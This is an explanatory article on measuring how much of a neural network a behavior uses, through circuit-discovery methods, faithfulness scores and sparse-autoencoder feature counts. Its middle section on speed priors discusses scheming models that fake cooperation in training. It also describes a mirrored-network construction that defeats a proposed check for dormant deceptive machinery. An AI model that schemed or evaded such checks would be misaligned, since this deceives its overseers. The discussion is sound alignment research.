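# Circuit size and active-feature counts as measures of how much of a neural network a behavior uses

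## Why count parts of a network that always does the same amount of arithmetic

Circuit size and active-feature counts measure how much of a neural network takes part in a given behavior, meaning a narrow input-output task such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Both measures come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which internal parts of a trained network produce its outputs. Most of that work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and scores every token that could come next.

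Timing a standard, or "dense", transformer doesn't show how much work a behavior takes, because the network does the same arithmetic whatever the token. Most of a layer's work is multiplication by weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. *DiffuMamba* (2025), a comparison of language-model architectures, uses the usual count of 2mn operations per token for a matrix with m rows and n columns, which is one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Attention, the step that brings information from other tokens into one token's list of numbers, adds about 4Ld operations per layer, where L is the number of tokens it covers and d is the length of each list.

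The 1.3-billion-parameter transformer in that paper has width d = 1,920. An ordinary layer of this width has about 12d² weights, which require roughly 88 million operations per token. Attention over 1,000 tokens adds about 8 million more, and attention over 65,000 tokens adds about 500 million. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) also counts a fixed number of operations per token for everything outside attention and counts attention separately. Neither formula depends on what the token is or how hard it is to predict. The number of operations does depend on a token's position in the text, but two prompts of equal length require the same amount of arithmetic even if one asks for 2 + 2 and the other for a step in a difficult proof. The multiplication still includes neurons whose output is zero.

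Some architectures vary how much arithmetic they do per token. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) describes a network that sends each token to a varying number of subnetworks, or "experts". Harder tokens received more experts under another routing scheme tested for comparison. Under the paper's own scheme, the number of experts varied less with difficulty and was highest for moderately difficult tokens. Recurrent transformers can run the same block more times for some tokens than for others. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found that the extra computation can come to track a task's complexity without any training signal about difficulty, although the models still failed on input sizes they had not been trained on. A dense model can also do more arithmetic by writing a longer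 chain of reasoning before it answers, but each token in the chain takes the standard amount.

Researchers usually measure how much computation a behavior uses within a single pass of a dense transformer by asking how much of the network they could remove without losing the behavior. They can't use time as the measure because the network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever the behavior.

### The network as a graph

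Asking that question requires a list of removable parts. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, describes them as most of the field does. Each token position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP has thousands of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream and add their results back into it.

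This arrangement lets researchers draw the network as a graph. A node is a head, an MLP block or a neuron, treated as a unit. An edge is a connection that carries one node's output to another. Because the stream is a sum, the input to a late head contains a separate contribution from every earlier head and MLP, and an experimenter can change one contribution without changing the others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of the early research, has only 144 heads and 12 MLPs, but nearly every early node connects to every later one, so the graph has more than ten thousand edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims carries out the behavior.

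### Ablation and faithfulness

Experimenters test such a claim by ablation. They replace a part's activation (the number or numbers it outputs) with a value that carries no information about the prompt. The replacement can be zero, the part's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on a different, "counterfactual" prompt.

A standard test behavior is indirect object identification. For example, the prompt "After Anna and Paul left the office, Paul handed the keys to" should end in "Anna". In a counterfactual prompt, Anna hands over the keys, so the right ending becomes "Paul". The experimenter runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores every activation, then runs the original prompt and overwrites chosen parts with the stored values. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports the usual argument for doing this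 instead of inserting zeros, which is that each part then holds a value it actually takes on some input. It also warns that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual brings in a random name, the experiment tests whether the model scores the correct name above a random one, not whether it produces the correct name.

The next step is to score what remains. The usual score is a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a candidate next token, and the difference here is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Paul". *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of errors in balancing parentheses, sets out the three runs that the comparison needs. The clean run is the full model on the original prompt. The corrupted run is the full model on the counterfactual prompt. In the circuit run the model receives the original prompt while the experimenter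 overwrites every part outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. Faithfulness is then

F = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose the intact model scores 3.0 (the clean score), the model with everything ablated scores −1.0 (the corrupted score), and the circuit scores 2.4. Then F = (2.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, so the circuit recovers 85 percent of the distance between the fully ablated model and the intact one. Dividing 2.4 by 3.0 would give 0.80, but that would be correct only if the fully ablated model scored zero.

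F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit omits parts that push toward the wrong name, it may score 3.8, which makes F 1.2. A circuit that scores −1.4 has an F of −0.1, which is worse than ablating everything. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists 59 circuits that a fast gradient-based method found at 5 percent circuit size. On the kind of data they were found on, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3, and four were at or below zero. The small size of such a circuit is not evidence that the behavior needs few parts, because the circuit does not produce the behavior.

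Circuit size is therefore meaningful only with a faithfulness threshold. It is the number of edges (or nodes, where stated) in the smallest circuit found that reaches the threshold. *Failure by Interference* required an average faithfulness of 0.9, using a score based only on the correct token. The circuit in the worked case would not reach that threshold, so its edge count would not be the circuit size.

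Faithfulness also measures only how much performance the circuit can support by itself, which is half of the everyday idea of "using" a part. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is gone. The paper adds a second measure, *kill*, which ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A circuit could score near 1 on faithfulness and low on *kill*. The network would then have a second set of components that can do the same job, and the size of either set would understate how much of the network is at work.

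Even when circuits are the same size, choosing among them by faithfulness can mean discarding a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Faithfulness sometimes ranked a circuit above another that did better on held-out behavior, which for most tasks was measured by how often the circuit's answers agreed with the intact model's.

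### Counting what is active

A cheaper kind of count skips the removal and records which parts switch on. An active neuron is an MLP neuron whose activation on a token is nonzero, or above some stated cutoff. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also count the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If x is the activation vector at some point in the model, the SAE approximates it as

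x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary's directions and the f's are their activations. A feature is one direction together with its activation. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, and L0 is the number that stay nonzero on one token, usually reported as an average over tokens. An SAE with 16,000 features that rewrites a token's activation with 60 of them has an L0 of 60 on that token. How far that figure reflects the model, and how far it reflects the SAE's own training settings, is a question in its own right.

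The two kinds of count can disagree in either direction. L0 includes a feature that is active on a prompt even if it has no effect on the answer, but a circuit need not include it. Features are also not necessarily better units than neurons. When Mueller and colleagues tested methods for locating the variables that a model uses to solve a task, SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activation vectors.

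### The speed prior

Much of the interest in these numbers is practical, because people want to prune models or find where to edit them. Some of it is more theoretical and comes from AI alignment, the study of whether the goals of AI systems match what their developers intend.

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training data. A prior, in this context, is a tendency of the training process to land on some of these settings over others. A speed prior favors those that need less computation. Some alignment researchers hope that such a prior would count against deceptive models, which perform well in training only because doing so helps them reach some other goal later. Besides solving the task, as an honest model does, a deceptive model also has to work out that it should solve the task for now.

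Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* divides this extra work into three kinds of reasoning. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its longer-term goal. It has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it is time to stop cooperating. If it also sabotages its developers in the meantime, it has to hide that. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input, and the first kind of reasoning takes at least ten steps before the model can start on the task. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the deception would then use around 0.1 percent of the available computation. He compares this with the parameters a simpler goal might save, which he puts at about 0.0001 percent of a trillion-parameter model, and judges the extra computation to be the larger of the two.

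He calls the calculation hazy. It may not apply to models with memory, which could store the conclusion instead of deriving it again on every input, or to models that do the extra reasoning alongside the main task. He also thinks other influences on training could easily outweigh differences of this size. Another difficulty is that all 10,000 steps in his example run whether or not the model schemes, so ten steps of scheming take up steps the task could have used, without lengthening the pass.

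The same difficulty affects attempts to build a speed prior into training. A 2022 proposal listed several penalties to add to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. They included the size of a network that grows as it trains, an estimate of its depth, and the number of activations in a forward pass, averaged over many instances of a task. In a dense transformer, the number of activations is constant if "activation" means any value the network computes. It is informative only if it excludes zeros or values that don't affect the output, which makes it one of the counts described above.

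### Minimal circuits and the fixed network

Some of this debate uses "circuit" in an older sense. In complexity theory, a boolean circuit is a network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Before the 2022 proposal, alignment researchers had asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain a deceptive optimizer. The intuitive answer is no, because if part of the circuit computes whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could omit that part and always predict well.

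The best-known reply uses a short proof to argue that a minimal circuit can be deceptive. Suppose the smallest circuit whose average score on some set of tasks reaches a threshold B works by searching for a good policy (a rule for how to act) and then running it. Learning to classify images from a handful of labelled examples is a task of this sort. Suppose also that on one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy. The proof then combines the set into one larger task, which begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. A circuit's expected score on the larger task equals its average score over the set, so the smallest circuit that reaches B on the larger task is the same circuit as before. It behaves deceptively whenever the draw selects the task on which its search finds the deceptive policy.

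The proof depends on its two suppositions. The argument for the second is that the fastest search for a policy doesn't look for the fastest policy, but takes whatever is easy to find, which may be unsafe. The first supposition drew more objections, because a circuit could store the right policies instead of searching for them. Defenders of the proof answer that a stored table grows with every task added to the set while a learning procedure stays the same size, so the learning procedure is smaller when the set is large enough. That seems right, but it makes the proof's result conditional on a very broad set of tasks.

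A more basic objection is that priors over circuit size don't apply to neural networks. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticized one argument for expecting deceptive AI, and one of the two raised this objection in the discussion that followed. They argued that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time the designers fixed in advance, rather than searching over circuits of different sizes, so there are no circuits of different sizes for a prior to rank. An opponent replied that it is trivially easy to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, and the objector asked to see an example.

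The objection defeats any argument based on the size or running time of the whole network, since these are the same for every setting of the weights. It does not rule out the weaker claim that training favors settings in which a given behavior uses less of the network. Carlsmith suggests this could happen because an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other tasks, which should improve overall performance. Weight decay could also have this effect. This common training technique shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights that contribute nothing drift toward zero. Testing whether either effect is strong enough to matter requires a way to measure how much of the network a behavior uses.

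Measuring how much of a network is used is easier than penalizing the parts that are rarely used. A related proposal, *training trace priors*, starts from the idea that a deceptive model must contain machinery that never runs in training, and would penalize gates or neurons that training seldom exercises. A critic described a network with two mirrored halves. On each input, one half does the work while the other does the opposite and has its output discarded. Every neuron then fires half the time, so the statistics look perfect whatever the network is doing. The proposal's author agreed that this construction works, though it doubles the size of the circuit, and worried more about subtler versions that would need only a few extra gates. The author also granted that turning a prior over boolean circuits into a penalty for neural networks is far from simple.

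### Three meanings of "cost"

These arguments slide between different quantities, all of which people call the cost of a computation.

The first is the number of operations executed, meaning the multiplications and additions the hardware performs. In a dense transformer, this number is the same for every behavior at a given position.

The second is capacity occupied, or how much of the network's fixed set of heads, neurons and weights a behavior needs. It can differ between behaviors, and between two models with the same behavior. It is close to what Carlsmith calls "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters that a network uses to encode an algorithm. He leaves open how to measure it. Circuit size is one rough measure, since a single edge between two heads represents many weights.

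The third is description length, the length of the program needed to state the algorithm. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" and takes the notion from Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. It depends on the programming language, and it does not always rise or fall with the other two. For example, a prompt might list who reports to whom in a company and ask for the manager five levels above a given employee. A program can solve this with a loop of two or three lines. A dense transformer has no loop within a pass and each layer has its own weights, so a model that climbs one level at a time needs a working copy of the rule in five successive places. Going from one level to five barely changes the description length, but it multiplies the capacity occupied by about five. The number of operations stays the same for prompts of the same length, because those layers run anyway.

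Counts of edges, neurons and features are measures of capacity. A speed prior, taken literally, concerns the number of operations or the time they take, so inferring a fast computation from a small circuit requires showing how the two are linked.

Even as a measure of capacity, a count leaves out how the parts are connected. A chain of thirteen nodes, each reading only the one before it, has twelve edges and is twelve steps deep. A circuit of twelve attention heads in a single layer, each writing straight to the output, also has thirteen nodes and twelve edges, ignoring the edges that bring in the prompt, but it is only one step deep. A speed prior based on depth would separate the two by a factor of twelve, while one based on circuit size would treat them as equal. Carlsmith's ten steps of extra reasoning form a chain like the first circuit. If a model could do that reasoning in parallel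 with the task, as he suspects some might, the delay would shrink or vanish while the edge count could stay the same.

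## How edges are counted by automated circuit discovery

The smallest circuit that reaches a given faithfulness threshold is hard to find because a network with n edges has 2ⁿ possible circuits. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges by the usual count, so nobody can test them all. Researchers found the early circuits by hand, ablating parts one after another and working back from the output. Since 2023 they have increasingly used algorithms to search for circuits, and each algorithm has a setting that determines how many edges it returns.

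The total number of edges depends on how finely researchers divide the attention heads. Each head takes query and key inputs from the residual stream, which together determine which positions it attends to, and a value input, which determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if each head is treated as having one input. Counting the three inputs separately gives 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) and 32,923 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The difference of 432 is three edges for each of the 144 heads, which is consistent with a graph that also links each head's query, key and value nodes to an output node.

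A made-up network with five edges makes the algorithms easier to follow. Its input is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Head A copies the input. Head B, in a later layer, computes 1.5 × input − 0.5 × A. The output score is 3 × A + B. The edges are input→A, input→B, A→B, A→output and B→output. On the original prompt, A and B are both 1 and the score is 4. On the counterfactual prompt, all three are 0, so a circuit's faithfulness is its score divided by 4.

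### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, automates the manual routine. It starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, using their values on the counterfactual prompt, and measures how far the output has moved. If the output has moved away from the full model's by less than a cutoff τ (tau), ACDC removes the edge permanently, and every later test runs with that edge ablated. The rule is

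remove the edge if D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. D is zero if they are identical.

The user chooses τ before knowing how many edges will be left. Suppose ACDC runs on the five-edge network, using the fall in the output score instead of D. With τ = 1.2 it removes B→output, because the score falls only from 4 to 3. The edges into B then have no effect, so it removes them too. It keeps A→output and input→A, because removing either would lower the score from 3 to 0. The resulting circuit has two edges and a faithfulness of 0.75. With τ = 0.8 it keeps B→output and removes only A→B, which raises the score to 4.5, so four edges remain. No positive τ returns all five, because removing A→B raises the score.

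Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. When they used the logit difference as the measure, ACDC missed the attention heads that push toward the wrong name. With KL divergence, it found these heads only at very small values of the threshold τ.

ACDC also never retests an edge it has removed, so its result can depend on the order of the tests. The paper's example is a tiny network that computes "x or y" as 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). If x and y are both 1, the output is 1. If ACDC tests x first, setting x to 0 leaves the output at 1, so it removes the edge from x. Setting y to 0 as well changes the output to 0, so it keeps the edge from y. ACDC therefore returns one edge for a computation with two inputs, and if it tested y first, it would keep the edge from x instead.

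The effect of τ is clearest in a four-layer model that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions. ACDC returned 34 of the model's 1,377 edges at τ = 0.095 and 258 at τ = 0.005. The 34-edge circuit had an average logit difference of −1.7, so on average it gave wrong names higher logits than the right one. The average logit difference was 0.48 for the full model and 0.58 for the 258-edge circuit.

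The best-known ACDC count is for a behavior called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 17. The score is the probability it gives to the valid numbers minus the probability it gives to the others. Using this score and a threshold of τ = 0.01585, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2 percent. All 68 belong to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version. The hand-found circuit scored 72 percent, against 84 percent for the full model. Conmy and colleagues don't report a score for the 68 edges, so 68 can't be treated as a circuit size.

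For indirect object identification, an ACDC run using KL divergence and a threshold of τ = 0.00398 kept 443 of 32,923 edges, or 1.3 percent. The circuit found by hand for this behavior has 1,041 edges in the same graph and a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The 443 edges included heads that the earlier manual study had not reported. The manual study may have missed these heads, or ACDC may have kept edges it didn't need, and the edge count alone doesn't show which.

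### Edge attribution patching

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found that it took more than five hours for 200 indirect-object prompts on GPT-2 small, a small model by current standards. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect instead. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients.

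The attribution score of an edge from node u to node v is

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ is u's output on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and L is a loss, usually the task score with its sign reversed. The gradient ∂L/∂(input of v) is the rate at which the loss changes with v's input. Multiplying it by the change in u's output estimates how much ablating the edge would change the loss, assuming the loss changes linearly. A node's input is the sum of its incoming edges, so all of those edges share one gradient. The method is fast because a single backward pass computes the gradients for all nodes.

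The user then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k, so this time the user sets the number of edges directly. The five-edge network contains only sums and multiples, so its scores are exact. The table adds the network's edges in order of their scores. The third column leaves out any edge that isn't on a path from the input to the output, because such an edge carries no information about the prompt.

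| k | Edge added (fall in output score if ablated alone) | Edges on a complete path | Circuit's score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A→output (3.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | input→A (2.5) | 2 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | input→B (1.5) | 2 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | B→output (1.0) | 4 | 4.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | A→B (−0.5) | 5 | 4.0 | 1.00 |

With a faithfulness threshold of 0.85, the circuit size is four edges. At k = 3 the method returns three edges, but one of them has no effect. This also happens in real models. When Hanna and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the EAP circuits with 100 and 200 edges had no complete path from input to output. Of 1,000 selected edges, 807 remained after they removed the dead ends.

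Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well its edges matched circuits found by hand, and it did better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave a better match than EAP alone. EAP's scores were poor estimates of the effect of ablating each edge. In the Python documentation task, they explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects and tended to exaggerate those effects by about a factor of two.

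Matching the nodes of a hand-found circuit turned out to be a weak test of faithfulness, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still lack a connection the behavior needs. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the nodes in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification. Its faithfulness was zero. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 percent.

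### EAP with integrated gradients

Part of the problem is that EAP measures the gradient at only one point. In the "x or y" network, both inputs are 1 on the original prompt, and a slight change to either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, so both edges score zero, even though removing both edges would change the output completely. When Conmy and colleagues tried an older method that uses nearly the same formula, it also found neither input.

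EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual prompt and the original. The prompts enter the model as lists of numbers, z′ and z, so the experimenter can blend them and run the model on each blend. The score becomes

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, …, m

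where m is the number of steps and k here counts the steps. For the "x or y" network with m = 5, the blends set both inputs to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The output rises at a rate of 1 with each input at the first two points and is flat at the other three. The average gradient is 0.4, so both edges get a score of 0.4 in absolute value. With many more steps the scores would approach 0.5 each, which together equal the change from removing both edges. EAP-IG would therefore keep two edges here where ACDC keeps one. Neither answer is a mistake, since the network reads both inputs but needs only one of them.

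Five steps were enough in practice, and circuits found with three were about as faithful. A simpler version that averages just the gradients on the two prompts, with no blends in between, did worse on only one of six tasks. Averaging also allows KL divergence to be used as the loss. EAP can't use it because the divergence between the unaltered model and itself is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

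Hanna and colleagues replaced the plain top-k cut with a greedy search, though the user still chooses how many edges to keep. The search starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every selected edge therefore has a path to the output, but some may have no path from the input.

In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. The difference was about 0.1 for small Greater-Than circuits and at least 0.2 for naming a capital's country. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. On indirect object identification, both methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the loss was the logit difference, while circuits built from measured ablation effects soon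 passed 0.8. Using a faster score instead of measuring ablation effects can therefore make a behavior appear to need more edges than it does.

In these experiments, circuits of 200 to 300 edges, less than 1 percent of the total, reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on two variants of Greater-Than and on naming a country's capital.

### Edge Pruning

ACDC and both versions of EAP judge edges individually, but the value of an edge can depend on which others are in the circuit. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts all of them together. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. Node v then receives from node u

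z × (u's current output) + (1 − z) × (u's output on the counterfactual prompt)

At z = 1 the edge is intact and at z = 0 it is fully ablated. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence between the masked model and the full one, plus a penalty

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target share. When training ends, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

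In many pruning methods, the user fixes a penalty weight, and a higher weight leaves fewer edges. Subnetwork probing, an earlier method that Conmy and colleagues adapted for comparison with ACDC, works this way. Edge Pruning adjusts its penalty weights, λ₁ and λ₂, during training, so the user controls the edge count through t, the target fraction of edges to remove. Runs usually remove slightly fewer edges than the target, and Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting t above 1, a target of more than 100 percent of the edges.

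Three of the methods were compared on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with prompts built from 30 sentence patterns. Each method removed about 96.6 percent of the edges. The table shows how far the resulting circuits were from the full model when each method had 200 prompts.

| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 seconds |
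| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 seconds |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69. ACDC and EAP both did worse than that with roughly 1,100 edges, while Edge Pruning found a much better circuit with the same number. In another comparison, Edge Pruning matched an ACDC circuit while using 2.65 times fewer edges (1.2 percent instead of 3.2 percent). On easier tests, which used a single sentence pattern or required the model only to choose between "he" and "she", the methods were close unless the circuits were very small.

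Edge Pruning can also handle much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3,872,820 edges, to find circuits for evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt gave only instructions, the circuit had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79.25 percent, compared with 82 percent for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, the circuit had 1,464 edges and an accuracy of 87.25 percent, compared with 89.25 percent for the full model. The first circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90 percent of prompts, so the two agree less closely than their accuracies suggest.

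Training a mask might build a circuit for a behavior that the network doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by scrambling a trained model's weights and searching again for circuits that reproduce the original model's output. Subnetwork probing had some success even on the scrambled model, so a small circuit found with learned masks may partly reflect the flexibility of the search. In a different test, Edge Pruning recovered exactly the right circuits, of 10 and 15 edges, in two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. ACDC also recovered both with zero ablation.

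### Which methods lead now

Later methods mostly combine or refine these. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the MIB benchmark in which each method produced circuits at nine fixed sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the network. One score averages faithfulness over those sizes, so it rewards circuits that outperform the full model. The other measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better.

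A hybrid method by Mondorf and colleagues had the best average faithfulness. It averages the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and a run of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Its results cover only the two smallest of the benchmark's four models.

Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong results on closeness to the full model, where lower scores are better. Their method discards edges whose scores change sign across resampled sets of prompts. It then chooses edges by solving an integer program, an optimization problem that standard software can handle, instead of adding them greedily. It scored 0.02 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, however, it scored 0.45, compared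 with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

EAP-IG remains a strong default. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version with blended inputs as the best on average in the original MIB comparison. The same paper still uses ACDC, the oldest of these algorithms, to study models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction to the estimates that goes beyond the straight-line assumption.

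These rankings don't directly show which method finds the smallest circuits, because the benchmark compares faithfulness at fixed sizes.

### Why every count is an upper bound

The main published counts come from different methods, settings and tests of success.

| Behavior and model | Method | Edges kept | Total edges | Share | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | ACDC | 68 | about 32,000 | 0.2% | none for this circuit |
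| Indirect object identification, GPT-2 small | ACDC | 443 | 32,923 | 1.3% | none for this circuit |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | ACDC | 258 | 1,377 | 19% | logit difference 0.58 (model 0.48) |
| Greater-Than with prices, GPT-2 small | EAP-IG | 300 | 32,491 | 0.9% | faithfulness of at least 0.85 |
| Greater-Than with number sequences, GPT-2 small | EAP-IG | 200 | 32,491 | 0.6% | faithfulness of at least 0.85 |
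| True-or-false expressions, CodeLlama-13B | Edge Pruning | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 0.03% | accuracy 79.25% (model 82%) |

The percentage of edges in a circuit is hard to compare across models because the total number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A circuit of 1,000 edges is a far smaller percentage of the edges in CodeLlama-13B than in GPT-2 small.

Each count is at best an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that reaches the threshold. If the algorithm finds a circuit of 300 edges, one of 200 may still exist, because the algorithm examined only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits. The bound can be loose. Edge Pruning needed less than half as many edges as ACDC for the same behavior in the same model. An integer program can find the best selection of edges for a given set of scores, but it may still miss the smallest circuit because the scores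 are only estimates of what each edge does.

The bound also applies only to the edges that were intact during the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that many studies test a circuit with every outgoing edge of a selected node intact, including edges that the algorithm had rejected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected edges. If a study reports the number of selected edges with accuracy from a test that kept the rejected edges too, the reported number is lower than the number of edges used to reach that accuracy.

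Arguments about speed priors depend on which of two behaviors uses less of the network, and two upper bounds can't show this. If a search returns 200 edges for one behavior and 300 for another, the second could still have the smaller minimum. The two Greater-Than variants in the table have these counts. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits above 100 edges only in steps of 100, so the price variant might have reached 0.85 with 201 edges, one more than the circuit for number sequences.

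## How the edge count changes with the threshold, the ablation and the unit

A search that ranks edges can return a circuit of any size, from one edge to the whole network. Let F(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit with k edges. Circuit size is the smallest k at which F(k) reaches the threshold, so it is one point on the curve of F(k). Changing the threshold changes the size, even for the same model, behavior and search.

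The table gives invented curves for two behaviors in a network of 10,000 edges.

| Edges kept (k) | Share of the network | F(k), behavior A | F(k), behavior B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
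| 5,000 | 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.80, behavior A's circuit has 100 edges and behavior B's has 200. At 0.95, A's has 2,000 and B's has 500. The order reverses because the two behaviors' curves cross between 200 and 500 edges.

Curves like these could easily arise if behavior A gets most of its score from a few strong edges and the last tenth from a great many weak ones, while behavior B depends on a few hundred edges that work only in combination. B's score then stays low until the circuit includes all of those edges, and adding more raises it little. Which behavior uses less of the network depends on how much of the behavior the circuit has to preserve. For curves that only rise, one behavior has the smaller circuit at every threshold only if its curve is never below the other's.

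Small changes in the threshold can also change the edge count a lot. Some of the studies described so far used a threshold of 0.85, and one used 0.9. Behavior A needs 200 edges to reach 0.85 and 500 to reach 0.9. Real curves can also fall as edges are added, as in the five-edge network, where four edges scored 1.13 and all five scored 1.00. A circuit that reaches the threshold can therefore drop below it when more edges are added.

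### Six choices in an ablation

The way an experimenter ablates the rest of the network can raise or lower the whole curve, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together define an ablation:

- the granularity of the graph, whose nodes can be layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons or SAE features;
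- the component to ablate, which can be a node, an edge or a "branch", meaning a complete path from input to output;
- the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, the activation on another prompt (resample ablation), or the activation after adding random noise to the input;
- the token positions, either all of them or only those the circuit doesn't claim;
- the direction, either overwriting activations on the original prompt or restoring the original activations during a run on the counterfactual prompt;
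- the set, either the circuit itself or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The meaning of a good score depends on the direction of the ablation and which part of the model it changes. The usual test overwrites everything outside the circuit, and a good circuit preserves the model's performance. The experimenter can instead run the counterfactual prompt and restore the original values inside the circuit, in which case a good circuit recovers the performance. In this second test, the original signal can leave the circuit and travel through edges outside it. The score then includes the effect of those edges, so it doesn't show whether the circuit is enough by itself.

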